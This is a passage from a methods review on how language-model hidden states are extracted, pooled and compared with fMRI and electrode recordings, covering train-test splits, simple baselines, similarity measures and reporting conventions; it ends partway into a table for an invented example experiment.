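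### Allowing for the delay in blood flow

The simplest correction is a fixed shift. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) averages the tokens within each scan and pairs the result with the brain signal 4 seconds later. This assumes that the delay is the same everywhere in the brain and that the response doesn't spread out over time.

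A more flexible method gives the regression several delayed copies of the text's vectors. If $h_t$ is the combined vector for scan $t$, the predictors for that scan are

$$H_t = [h_t,\, h_{t-1},\, \ldots,\, h_{t-k}],$$

and the predicted response of a voxel, apart from a constant, is

$$\hat v_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j \cdot h_{t-j}.$$

Each voxel has its own weights $w_j$ for each delay, so the regression can estimate how quickly that voxel responds and for how long. With a scan every 2 seconds, the fixed 4-second shift is the special case in which all the weights except $w_2$ are zero.

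Adding delayed copies makes the regression larger. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 768 dimensions, the current vector and four delayed copies make 3,840 predictors. The model response that the analyst compares with a single scan also covers about 10 seconds of speech. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* combines the two methods, using a three-lobed Lanczos filter followed by four delays that cover 8 seconds.

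### The LITcoder comparison

Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) present *LITcoder*, an open-source library that lets analysts change one of these choices while keeping the others fixed. To decide which options to include, they compared the methods of Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), Antonello and colleagues (2023), Caucheteux and colleagues (2023), and Oota and colleagues (2023).

| Study | From tokens to scans | Delayed copies | Preceding text |
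|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues | last token | none | full window |
| Antonello and colleagues | Lanczos filter | 4 | half window |
| Caucheteux and colleagues | sum or mean | 6 | full window |
| Oota and colleagues | Lanczos filter | 8 | full window |

With a full window, the model receives a fixed amount of text before every word. With a half window, the start of the text moves forward by half the window's length at a time, which saves computation but gives some words up to twice as much preceding text as others. No two of the four studies used all the same settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

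Binhuraib and colleagues tested the options with the smallest GPT-2 model on three fMRI data sets of people listening to stories. In the first, eight people each heard about six hours of stories. In the second, 18 people heard a 56-minute story, and in the third, 49 people heard *The Little Prince* in English. Taking the last token in each scan consistently scored lower than the other methods. The mean and the sum performed about equally well, and the Lanczos filter matched or slightly exceeded them.

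GPT-2's last token could reflect everything said during the scan, but its lower scores suggest that much of the useful information stays at the earlier tokens. The other three methods score similarly, and the comparison covers only one small model at its best layer for each data set, so it gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

Adding delayed copies improved the predictions until the copies covered about 9 to 12 seconds in the two data sets with a scan every 2 seconds, and a somewhat shorter span in the one with a scan every 1.5 seconds. Adding more copies helped little or lowered the scores, probably because the regression began to fit noise.

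Slowly sampled brain data can retain information that helps predict faster recordings. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that further training language models to predict fMRI data also improved their predictions of fast recordings from electrodes on the brain. The improvement remained when the researchers cut the fMRI data to one sample every 4 seconds.

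Fast recordings instead contain many samples for each word, so the analyst has to choose which moment to use. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) avoids this choice by computing a separate score for each layer at each moment before and after a word begins. The order of the layers matched the timing of the brain responses better in larger models and with more preceding text. A score at a single fixed delay would hide this pattern and could favor whichever layer fits best at that delay.

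### A re-analysis of three data sets

The most thorough test of how such choices affect conclusions is *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, which Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. They re-examined the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which had three influential findings:

- GPT2-XL, a causal model with 48 layers, predicted brain activity best of 43 models.
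- Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better.
- Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well.

Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that the brain's language system is built around prediction, and that the transformer design itself may be somewhat brain-like.

Hadidi and colleagues used the same three data sets, which differ in how much text each measurement covers.

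| Data set | Participants and task | One measurement covers | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 people reading short passages | a sentence | 627 |
| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes) | 5 people reading 52 eight-word sentences | a word | 416 |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 people listening to 8 stories | 2 seconds of speech | 1,317 |

They tested 45 models, 36 of them from the original study, and ran each contextual model with last-token, mean and sum pooling. For Blank2014, they paired each scan with text from 4 seconds earlier. They also corrected an error in the input strings for Pereira2018. Schrimpf and colleagues had accidentally included sentences from other passages on the same topic in the models' context, along with the earlier sentences of the same passage.

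Finally, they compared two ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. A *shuffled split*, which Schrimpf and colleagues had used and Kauf and colleagues used in their main analysis, assigns measurements individually and at random. A *contiguous split* keeps each passage, sentence or story together.

### How pooling favored causal models

On Pereira2018, the pooling rule largely determined whether causal models seemed more brain-like than bidirectional ones. Hadidi and colleagues compared each of 10 causal transformers with each of 28 bidirectional ones, giving 280 pairs. The causal model was significantly better in 51.1 percent of pairs with last-token pooling, but in under 10 percent with mean or sum pooling. All these results use contiguous splits, so the difference isn't due to how the data were divided.

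The last token of every sentence in this data set is a period. A causal model is trained to use the period's vector to predict how the next sentence begins, while a bidirectional model's training doesn't specifically require that vector to hold the sentence's content. This probably explains why last-token pooling put bidirectional models at a disadvantage, although Hadidi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

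A non-significant difference among ten participants doesn't show that two models are equally good. But the same participants provided the data for all three pooling rules, so a small sample can't explain why the advantage mostly disappeared with the mean and the sum. The apparent advantage showed up with last-token pooling, which had the lowest overall scores of the three rules on Pereira2018.

### A baseline that encodes only closeness in time

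Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, which is called autocorrelation. With a shuffled split, a regression can use this similarity to predict that a sentence's response will resemble the responses to its neighbours. This probably helped Kauf and colleagues' random word lists to predict brain responses.

To measure how far this alone can go, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that has no information about the words. For Pereira2018, it works as follows:

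1. Give each sentence a vector with one dimension for every sentence in the experiment. Put a 1 in the sentence's own dimension and 0 in all the others.
2. Blur the 1 over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage, so that adjacent sentences get similar vectors.
3. Leave the dimensions of all other passages at 0, so that sentences from different passages have nothing in common.
4. Fit a regression from these vectors to the brain data, exactly as for a language model.

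Suppose the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training set and the second is in the test set. The regression learns weights for the dimensions that the three sentences share, so its prediction for the second falls roughly between the responses to the other two. With a contiguous split, the whole passage is in the test set. The passage's dimensions were 0 throughout training, so the regression learns no weights for them and the baseline's score is zero by design.

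With shuffled splits, this baseline matched or outperformed GPT2-XL on all three data sets under every pooling rule used for GPT2-XL, and GPT2-XL was never significantly better. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but were significantly higher than the baseline's.

Two models can have equal scores and still predict different parts of the data, so Hadidi and colleagues also measured the overlap. They used $R^2$, the share of the variance in the held-out data that a model explains. The share of the language model's predictivity that a baseline accounts for is

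$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{language model}}},$$

where $R^2_{\text{both}}$ comes from a regression with both sets of predictors. If adding the language model to the baseline explains nothing more, $\Omega$ is 100 percent. By this measure, closeness in time accounted for over 80 percent of GPT2-XL's predictivity on Pereira2018, over 50 percent on Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100 percent on Blank2014.

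Sentences in the same passage of Pereira2018 are similar in content, and Hadidi and colleagues say that the baseline probably captures some of that similarity. The data don't show how much, so these figures don't establish that over 80 percent of the result has nothing to do with language. But a score that a model with no information about the words can match is poor evidence about how the brain processes language.

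Binhuraib and colleagues found the same inflation in two of their story data sets. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and removing the scans next to each boundary lowered the scores a little further. Delayed copies make these boundary scans a particular problem because, with four delays, the predictors for the first four scans of a test block include text from the training block before it.

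### How the split reverses the layer profile

The split also determines which layers seem to match the brain. Hadidi and colleagues computed GPT2-XL's score at each layer with both kinds of split, then correlated the two sets of scores.

| Data set | Last token | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Blank2014 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

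On Pereira2018, the early and late layers did best with shuffled splits and the intermediate layers did best with contiguous ones. An analyst who chose the best layer with a shuffled split would therefore have picked one of the worse layers under the stricter contiguous split. The rankings likely differ because shuffled splits favor layers in which sentences from the same passage have similar vectors, whether or not those layers contain information that carries over to new passages.

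The inflation was less serious on Fedorenko2016, where the layer profiles largely agreed. Electrode signals change faster than blood flow, so neighbouring measurements are probably less alike.

Kauf and colleagues had defended shuffled splits, arguing that they expose the regression to a wider range of topics during training. Hadidi and colleagues kept much of this benefit with contiguous splits by holding out at most one passage per topic at a time. Pereira2018 has three or four passages on each topic, so the training set always contained others on the same topic.

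With contiguous splits and the best pooling rule for each model, most of the original conclusions no longer held. Causal transformers no longer consistently predicted brain activity better than bidirectional transformers or recent recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. Among models that use context, a model's ability to predict the next word no longer correlated significantly with neural predictivity on any data set. Fixed word vectors such as GloVe still predicted brain activity less well than models that use context.

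### A baseline that encodes only position and word rate

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of closeness in time, but other simple signals carry over from one passage to another. The first sentence of any passage may evoke a different response from the fourth, and longer sentences may evoke a different response from shorter ones. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate, with a version for each data set:

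- For Pereira2018, four numbers show where a sentence comes in its passage, with some blurring between neighbouring positions. A fifth gives its number of words.
- For Fedorenko2016, one number rises steadily from the first word of the sentence to the last, and eight more mark the individual positions. Each measurement covers one word, so there is no word rate.
- For Blank2014, a set of signals rises over the first scans of a story and then stays level. Another number gives the words spoken during each scan.

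With contiguous splits, this baseline did about as well as fixed word vectors on Pereira2018. It rivalled the contextual models on Fedorenko2016 and outperformed them on Blank2014. Hadidi and colleagues also combined the baseline with GloVe's fixed word vectors on Pereira2018. The table shows the share of GPT2-XL's predictivity that each baseline accounts for.

| Data set | Closeness in time, shuffled split | Position and word rate, contiguous split |
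|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | over 80% | over 85%, with GloVe added |
| Fedorenko2016 | over 50% | over 80% |
| Blank2014 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The best figures for Pereira2018 without GloVe come from an earlier paper by the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024). Sentence position and length alone accounted for 39.1 percent of GPT2-XL's predictivity in the 384-sentence experiment and 60.7 percent in the 243-sentence one. In the larger experiment, $R^2$ was 0.0315 for GPT2-XL alone, 0.0147 for position and length, and 0.0340 for the two together. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0193, or about 61 percent of what it explained alone, which leaves about 39 percent for the baseline. Even the combined model explained only about 3 percent of the variance in the recordings.

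Untrained models turned out to be even simpler to explain. Position and word rate accounted for over 98 percent of the predictivity of an untrained GPT2-XL on every data set. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights can represent these properties on Pereira2018:

1. The position vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in a passage get similar sums.
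2. The feed-forward step uses a function that lets positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. Inputs that average zero therefore produce outputs with a positive average.
3. Every token's vector receives this positive shift, and summing over tokens adds up the shifts. The size of the sum then reveals how many tokens the sentence has.

Sentence length affects the sum, so the extraction rule creates part of the signal. The good scores of untrained models do not necessarily mean that the transformer design resembles the brain.

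Sentence length may also help explain Parra's finding that brain scores fall when a model's position vectors are set to zero. Parra used the 243-sentence experiment, where Feghhi and colleagues found length to be especially important. The average of a sentence's position vectors depends on the number of tokens in the sentence, so setting these vectors to zero removes information about length from a mean over tokens. Parra used this mean only for causal models, which could explain why their scores fell further.

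The baseline also makes it harder to separate word meaning from syntax. Position and word rate accounted for about 55 percent of GloVe's predictivity on Pereira2018 and over 80 percent of the predictivity of a set of syntax vectors. Hadidi and colleagues made these vectors by averaging GPT2-XL's vectors over sentences with the same structure but different words. They conclude that Pereira2018 is poorly suited to showing which linguistic properties a model shares with the brain. This weakens the case for Kauf and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the same data, that word meaning matters more than syntax.

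### What the baselines leave open

A high $\Omega$ shows that a baseline could explain the language model's result, not that it does. If position and content vary together, $\Omega$ credits the baseline with everything they both predict. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. The passages in one Pereira2018 experiment also present information in a consistent order. Hadidi and colleagues accept that responses predicted by position may reflect content, position itself, or both.

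They also describe several limits of the study:

- The data sets are small, and their texts are short passages, isolated sentences, or stories written to contain unusual syntax. Many recent studies use engaging stories and record far more data from each person.
- With so few measurements, the regression may overfit a model with thousands of dimensions more than a baseline with five, which puts language models at a disadvantage.
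- $\Omega$ is unstable when the language model explains almost nothing. This applies to Blank2014, where Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL performed at chance, so the figure of nearly 100 percent means little.
- They chose the best layer by its score on the test data, as Schrimpf and colleagues had done. To make the comparison fair, they tried as many settings for the baselines as GPT2-XL has layers. Choosing on separate validation data gave nearly identical results.
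- They analysed only brain regions that respond selectively to language. Simple baselines may do relatively worse elsewhere.
- They used the existing preprocessed recordings and didn't test whether other preprocessing would change the results.

Shuffled splits are also less common in studies of other data sets, appearing in only one of the 28 that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed. Their results are therefore a strong case against particular findings, but not against all comparisons of language models with the brain.

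### Evidence from longer narratives

Studies with longer stories show mixed results on the link between next-word prediction and neural predictivity, though Hadidi and colleagues say the results lean positive. Several larger studies found that models that predict the next word better also fit brain data better. But one found this only among models of the same type, and another found that the two measures can diverge as training continues.

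Results from LITcoder also suggest that language models do more than track word rate. On all three story data sets, GPT-2 and a small Pythia model predicted responses in language regions better than word rate or fixed word vectors did. Larger Pythia models did better still on the data set with the most recordings per person. However, Binhuraib and colleagues compared only the scores and didn't measure how much the predictions overlapped.

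An analyst can also include the simple signals in the regression. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, using fMRI data from 63 people listening to stories. For each scan, they gave BERT the current words and those of the 20 preceding scans, but averaged only the vectors for the current scan's tokens. They fitted these averages together with word rate, phonemes, phoneme rate and a marker for silence, then left the extra signals out of the predictions. BERT's vectors still outperformed GloVe's in several language regions. The added signals didn't include position in the story, which can matter near the beginning. Antonello and colleagues found that the brain signal drifted over roughly the first 100 seconds of a story, and removed that period from their test data.

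Model vectors have a smaller advantage under stricter controls. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with blocked splits, which hold out continuous stretches of data. The controls included random vectors with the same number of dimensions, model vectors shifted in time, and vectors from text with shuffled tokens. In two datasets recorded with electrodes in the brain, 67 of 432 combinations (about 16 percent) of model, layer and other settings beat all the controls.

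This is a demanding test because Jia compared each result with whichever control did best, which inflates the control's score just as picking the best layer inflates a model's. The 432 combinations also share participants and models, so they aren't independent tests. The result still shows that language models can predict more than these controls do, but only in some settings.

### Sparse features and surprisal as the response

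All the methods so far use hidden states as the predictors, and hidden states mix many kinds of information. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) instead defines the response using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The paper also adds *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable each token is under the model, to estimate how hard a sentence is to process.

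If $f$ is the autoencoder's conversion of a hidden state into features, the response vector for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$r = \Big[\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(h_t),\quad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\ \Big],$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_t$ after reading the text before it. The first part comes from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and replaces 2,304 dimensions with about 32,000 features, most of them zero for any one token. The second part is a single number that comes from the model's output.

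The brain data come from eight people who listened to 200 unrelated sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues fitted the encoding model in three steps:

1. They kept the 8,000 features that correlated most strongly with the voxel's response in the training data.
2. A regression that sets most weights to zero then selected a small number of these, 18 on average.
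3. A ridge regression used the selected features and surprisal to predict the held-out sentences. It always included surprisal, so that they could compare the full model with surprisal alone.

The sparse features predicted the responses about as well as the original hidden states. Separating out surprisal showed a difference between voxels that one overall score would have hidden. Both the features and the hidden states improved significantly on surprisal alone in voxels that respond to how abstract or concrete a sentence is, but neither did in voxels that respond more strongly to difficult sentences.

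Brain regions showed a similar contrast, with surprisal alone doing relatively well in frontal language regions and temporal regions gaining more from the features. Two other data sets showed the same pattern, including one in which people listened to stories. For the stories, Lepori and colleagues averaged tokens within words and words within 2-second scans, held out one whole story at a time, and didn't score the first 100 seconds of each story. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on isolated sentences or on a train-test split that rewards closeness in time.

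Lepori and colleagues used an existing autoencoder that arranges its features from general to specific. The 128 most general features, 0.4 percent of the total, predicted responses in language regions better than all the others combined. They take this as a sign that the brain and the model share broad features of language. But with only 200 sentences, a regression may not reliably find a few useful features among more than 30,000, and a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could hide finer distinctions.

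*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) applies sparse features to a larger data set, in which eight people each listened to about six hours of stories. It divides the explained variance among groups of features, which is another way to separate kinds of information.

Sparse features still depend on the extraction rule. One of the two features that Lepori and colleagues' regressions selected most often, number 44, is active on the first token of a sentence, so its mean over the sentence shrinks as the number of tokens grows, just as a massive activation's does. Lepori and colleagues therefore label it "token count". All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher token count means that the tokenizer split more of them, and it mostly splits rare words. The feature may predict brain activity because rare words are harder to process,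 but it does so only because the mean includes the first token. Adding word frequency as a separate predictor would test that explanation.

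## Conventions proposed for comparable analyses

Researchers haven't agreed on an extraction rule. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues write in *From Language to Cognition* (2025) that the field has no standard for comparing models with brain data across data sets and conditions. Analysts apply one fixed rule to every model, use whichever rule scores best for each model, average over a set of rules chosen in advance, or try many rules and report how often the conclusion holds.

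### One fixed rule for every model

Brain-Score is a public library that scores language models on how well they match human brain recordings and behaviour. A score of 1 means that a model matches the data as well as noise allows. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, describes its extraction rule:

1. The benchmark presents the sentences of a passage, or the pieces of a story, in order.
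2. At each step, the model reads all the text so far, joined by spaces.
3. If the text exceeds the model's limit, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, the tokenizer drops the earliest tokens.
4. The response vector is the activation at the final token in the chosen layer.

The rule is easy to repeat, and nobody can adjust the context or token position to help a particular model.

The layer, however, is not fixed, and Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* describes it as the main choice a submitter makes. According to BERG's *brainscore language*, a page about software that predicts fMRI responses to new sentences, submitters name the layer that best predicts the brain's language network. The tutorial's example for DistilGPT-2 uses the output of the feed-forward step in the last layer, which is only what that step adds to the hidden state. Two analysts who both report "layer 6" may therefore have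 used different vectors, one the feed-forward output and the other the full hidden state.

A fixed rule can also favor one architecture, as last-token pooling favored causal models on Pereira2018. In a more extreme case, AlKhamissi and colleagues built small networks with random weights and read each one at the last token. Transformers and recurrent networks predicted brain activity better than networks that process every token separately. The separate-token networks could not represent the sentence under this rule, because their last vector contains nothing about the earlier words. A simple average over token vectors also predicted brain activity better than these networks did. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that combining context drives the match with the brain. The averaging result also shows that pooling can supply context that a network lacks.

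Tokenizers can split the same content into different numbers of tokens, and two studies handle this with different fixed rules. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compares only the final token's vector in the last layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) compares English prompts with their translations by averaging over all tokens, and describes this as robust to differences in tokenization. Both rules give one vector per text, so differences in token count alone are not a reason to prefer either. But averaging makes cosine similarity depend on text length, which matters when a tokenizer splits one language into more pieces than another.

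Even a simple rule leaves some details unspecified. In Brain-Score's version of Pereira2018, the preceding text comes from the same passage of about four sentences in the 384-sentence experiment, but from a whole topic of about ten sentences in the 243-sentence experiment, so it can include text from other passages. Hadidi and colleagues corrected this kind of mixing, but studies that use Brain-Score unchanged still have it.

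Parra's code also truncated long texts in two different ways, both of which fit the description "the final token after cumulative context". It dropped the earliest tokens for the encoding models, as Brain-Score does, but the latest ones for RSA. In Blank2014, 417 of the 1,317 input strings exceeded the limit, and dropping their latest tokens made 411 of them identical to an earlier string. RSA scores were close to zero for every model, and Parra doesn't interpret them.

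### The best rule for each model

The same layer or token position can hold different information in different models. If a comparison uses one fixed rule to select the layer and position, its results partly reflect how well that rule suits each model. Choosing the best rule for each model avoids this problem.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* takes this approach with 15 models, four of which also process images. The brain recordings come from 17 people who saw 180 concepts in three formats: a word in a sentence, a word among related words, and a picture with the word. The researchers tried every layer with both last-token and mean pooling. For FLAVA, whose text encoder is bidirectional, they also tried the CLS vector. They reported only the best combination for each model, brain region and format.

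Choosing the combination of layer and pooling by its average score on the same five test folds used for the reported results inflated those results. There were 24 combinations to choose from for the smallest GPT-2 and 96 for GPT-2 XL.

The flexibility may also have hidden real differences between models. The researchers found no strong differences in neural predictivity, which they attribute to choosing the best layer for every model and tuning the ridge penalty for every fold. They therefore added RSA, which has no regression weights to fit. It showed no clear effect of model size or instruction tuning either, but they had again chosen the best layer and pooling rule for each model. In the RSA analysis, they also scored the shuffled baseline at its own best layer, a useful safeguard because it gave the baseline a similar chance to benefit from luck.

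Choosing the best layer can't correct a problem in the input string. The researchers entered each group of related words as a list starting with the concept word, such as "bird nest flock mating beak winged". In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, which add no start token by default, the concept word would be at the first position, so its own vector probably contributes little. The words after it still help identify the concept.

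### Same operation or same function

"Comparable" means that the analyst performs the same operation on every model if the rule is fixed, but if the analyst chooses the best rule for each model, it means taking the vector that serves the same function in each, even if the operation differs.

Applying the same operation to different models can yield vectors with the same function. Klabunde and colleagues argue that the final token's last-layer vector has a similar meaning across their models, because each model uses it to predict the next token. This reasoning applies to causal models but not to BERT. The benchmark *ReSi* therefore uses the vector that each model passes to its final classifier. This is the CLS vector in BERT and the final token's vector in SmolLM2, a causal model, so the vectors have the same function although they are extracted differently.

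Choosing what to compare by brain score is circular, because it defines the function as whatever best predicts the recordings and so uses the result of the comparison to decide what to compare. A separate test of function avoids this. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by looking for areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords. AlKhamissi and colleagues apply the same contrast to language models and keep the 128 most selective units in each model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) had already selected units in a similar way.

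When predictors were selected without the brain data they would later be used to predict, and every regression had the same number of them, model size no longer reliably predicted the match with the brain across eight Pythia models. Some of the advantage of larger models in other studies may therefore come from having more predictors.

The contrast may not isolate language in a model, though. Tokenizers usually split nonwords into more pieces than ordinary words, so some of the selected units may respond to that difference instead. The contrast also selects individual units, so rotating the hidden states could change which units are selected even though the distances between the states would stay the same.

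### A summary fixed in advance

Parra tested whether training on computer code makes a model's vectors resemble brain activity. Parra trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 design, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code, then gave them all the English sentences from the brain experiments. Parra had decided beforehand to summarise each model by its average neural predictivity over all twelve layers, which prevented picking a favorable layer after seeing the scores.

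| Data set | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024, 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The story-trained models did significantly better than the code-trained ones on the first two data sets but not on the others. The code-trained models scored close to models with random weights on every data set.

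An average over layers can hide an effect that occurs in only one of them. On the 243 sentences, the largest gap between story and code models was 0.079, at the fifth layer. If the gap had existed only there, the twelve-layer averages would have differed by less than 0.007. Parra therefore also compared the layers individually and found a significant gap at every layer except the first, so the average is a fair summary here.

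Results also depend on whether the analyst takes the mean or the median over voxels or electrodes. Brain-Score takes the median, while Parra takes the mean. In the models Parra checked, the two differed by 0.005 to 0.010, more than the 0.004 difference between code training and random weights on the 243 sentences.

Parra recommends reporting scores as gains over a matched model with random weights. Here, that would have prevented a misleading conclusion from the code models' scores, which are all positive. But the study had only three random models. On the 243 sentences, the gap of 0.053 between story and code models was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the slightly larger gain of 0.057 from story training was not. Random models need no training, so a study could easily include many more.

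### Running many rules

An analyst can test whether the conclusion depends on the choice of rule. Proietti (2025) fitted encoding models for every layer with nine context lengths, from 1 to 640 words. The language models included Mamba and Zamba2, which combines Mamba's design with attention. Under this design, a 48-layer model would need 432 fits for each voxel. Software makes this practical. For example, the program in LITcoder's *Language Model Features Tutorial* stores the vectors of all layers together.

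The results are most useful when the analyst reports which choices change the conclusion. Suppose model A predicts brain activity better than model B under 20 of 24 rules. If the four exceptions all use the last token, the conclusion depends on pooling. If they are scattered, noise is a more likely explanation. Reporting only that model A did better under 83 percent of rules would not distinguish these two cases.

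The percentage also depends on which rules the analyst includes. Sum and mean pooling give identical cosine matrices, so including both counts one result twice. Rules with a known defect don't deserve equal weight. For example, CLS vectors from the first layers of multilingual BERT contain almost nothing about the sentence, so a conclusion about sentence meaning isn't weakened if it fails for them. Choosing the rules before the analysis, and giving a reason for each, would limit these problems.

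A conclusion can also hold under every pooling rule because all the analyses share a flaw. With shuffled splits, the baseline that encodes only closeness in time matched or outperformed GPT2-XL under all three pooling rules. Varying the pooling rule alone would not have revealed that the split was responsible, so the analyst also has to vary the data split and baselines.

### What to require beyond a prediction score

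Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that a good prediction score isn't enough to show that a model and the brain are organised alike. Jia calls any reproducible statistical link a "correspondence" and reserves "alignment" for a result that meets four requirements:

1. **Prediction.** The model's vectors must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than the best of several controls, such as vectors shifted in time.
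2. **Relations.** Each part of the brain has a pattern of stronger and weaker links with the other parts. The model's links with those parts must resemble this pattern more than the best control's links do.
3. **Specific mechanisms.** Removing one kind of information from the vectors, such as surprisal, must reduce predictions of the matching brain response more than predictions of other responses.
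4. **Reliability.** The result must be large enough relative to how well brain recordings match one another.

The result must also survive the controls overall and replicate across participants or recording sessions. With 1 for each condition met and 0 for each one missed, the decision is a product:

$$G = g_1\, g_2\, g_3\, g_4\, c\, \rho,$$

where $c$ stands for the controls and $\rho$ for replication. A single failure makes $G$ zero, however good the prediction score.

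Jia applied this test to models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using electrode recordings and magnetoencephalography. None of the 146 final cases passed, although many of the preliminary comparisons would have met looser criteria.

| Looser criterion | Comparisons that meet it | Comparisons tested |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions correlate positively with the recordings | 35 | 414 |
| Predictions beat the simple features | 196 | 414 |
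| The model's pattern of links resembles the brain's at all | 1,224 | 2,304 |
| Removing a kind of information lowers the score at all | 2,710 | 4,320 |

The first two rows show a weakness in the evidence. Only 35 comparisons had a positive correlation, so at least 161 of the 196 that beat the simple features didn't predict the recordings at all and were only less bad than the baseline. Jia concludes that the controls explain the apparent matches, but most of these comparisons showed hardly any match. The study therefore provides little evidence about data sets in which models predict well.

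To test whether a real match could pass, Jia also used one brain recording in place of a model. In one electrode data set, repeated recordings passed the relations test on all nine summary measures. In another, recordings from different people failed the test overall, so a model's failure there isn't informative. Jia didn't report this check for a third data set, recorded with magnetoencephalography, which contributed 134 of the 146 final cases. Simulated data with a known match passed all four requirements.

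The strict rule also makes the four requirements less independent than they appear. All 4,320 tests of specific mechanisms failed automatically because no case had met the prediction requirement. For most studies, Jia's comparison with strong controls is more useful than the all-or-nothing decision. The comparison can also produce positive results, as it did for some settings in Jia's other study, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*.

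### Relying on one similarity measure

*ReSi* tests 24 similarity measures on networks whose true similarity is partly known. For example, networks trained on correct labels should differ from networks trained on random labels. No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, but eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

The table shows some results for BERT models that classify film reviews, based on their CLS vectors. The *Procrustes* distance is the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit another as closely as possible. *Jaccard similarity* is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Higher numbers are better in every column.

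| Measure | Tracks differences in output | Detects random training labels | Detects reliance on shortcuts | Orders layers by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, tables scaled to norm 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, no scaling | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

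All five measures order the layers well, so success on that test does little to predict how a measure will do on the other tests. The two Procrustes measures differ only in scaling, yet one is much better at detecting random labels. Scaling evidently removes information about the training that is contained in the size of the vectors.

Klabunde and colleagues found similar disagreement between four measures when comparing 11 larger models, though all four ignore rotation and uniform scaling. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the measures' rankings of model similarity had an average correlation of only 0.35. On a programming test, with two more models included, the average was 0.65. Knowing which transformations a measure ignores therefore isn't enough to predict its results.

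For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on pairwise distances. Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA because they consider it unaffected by text length. But *ReSi* compares models only with other models, and only at the last layer. When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with brain recordings, CKA gave random token sequences about the same score as real text, and scored untrained models above trained ones. CKA's upward bias with few items may partly explain these results. Encoding models separated real from random text more clearly than RSA did. A recommendation based on comparing models with each other should therefore be tested before it is applied to brain data.

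Two measures can also give different results on the same brain data. On Pereira2018's 384 sentences, Parra's story-trained models had higher neural predictivity than the code-trained ones at 11 of 12 layers, but models trained on machine code scored highest with RSA. A study using only one of these methods would have reported a clear winner. In the earlier study of position vectors, Parra supplemented CKA with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the internal distances of two sets of points. It also showed a poorer match in some of the inner layers without position vectors. When two measures give similar results, those results are less likely to come from the peculiarities of one measure, although both can share a bias.

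### A minimal reporting record

A short record of each choice would let readers see where two studies differ. Some model pages already contain part of such a record. For example, BERG's page for *fmri tuckute 2024 GPT2 XL* lists the layer (22), how the developers chose it (cross-validation), the training sentences and the noise ceiling for each brain region.

The table gives a fuller record of an invented experiment. An analyst compares a 24-layer causal model with fMRI responses to 240 sentences. The sentences form three four-sentence passages on each of 20 topics. The main analysis is an encoding model, and RSA is a second measure. The example item is "The bridge was closed."

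| Entry | Invented experiment | Basis for the entry |
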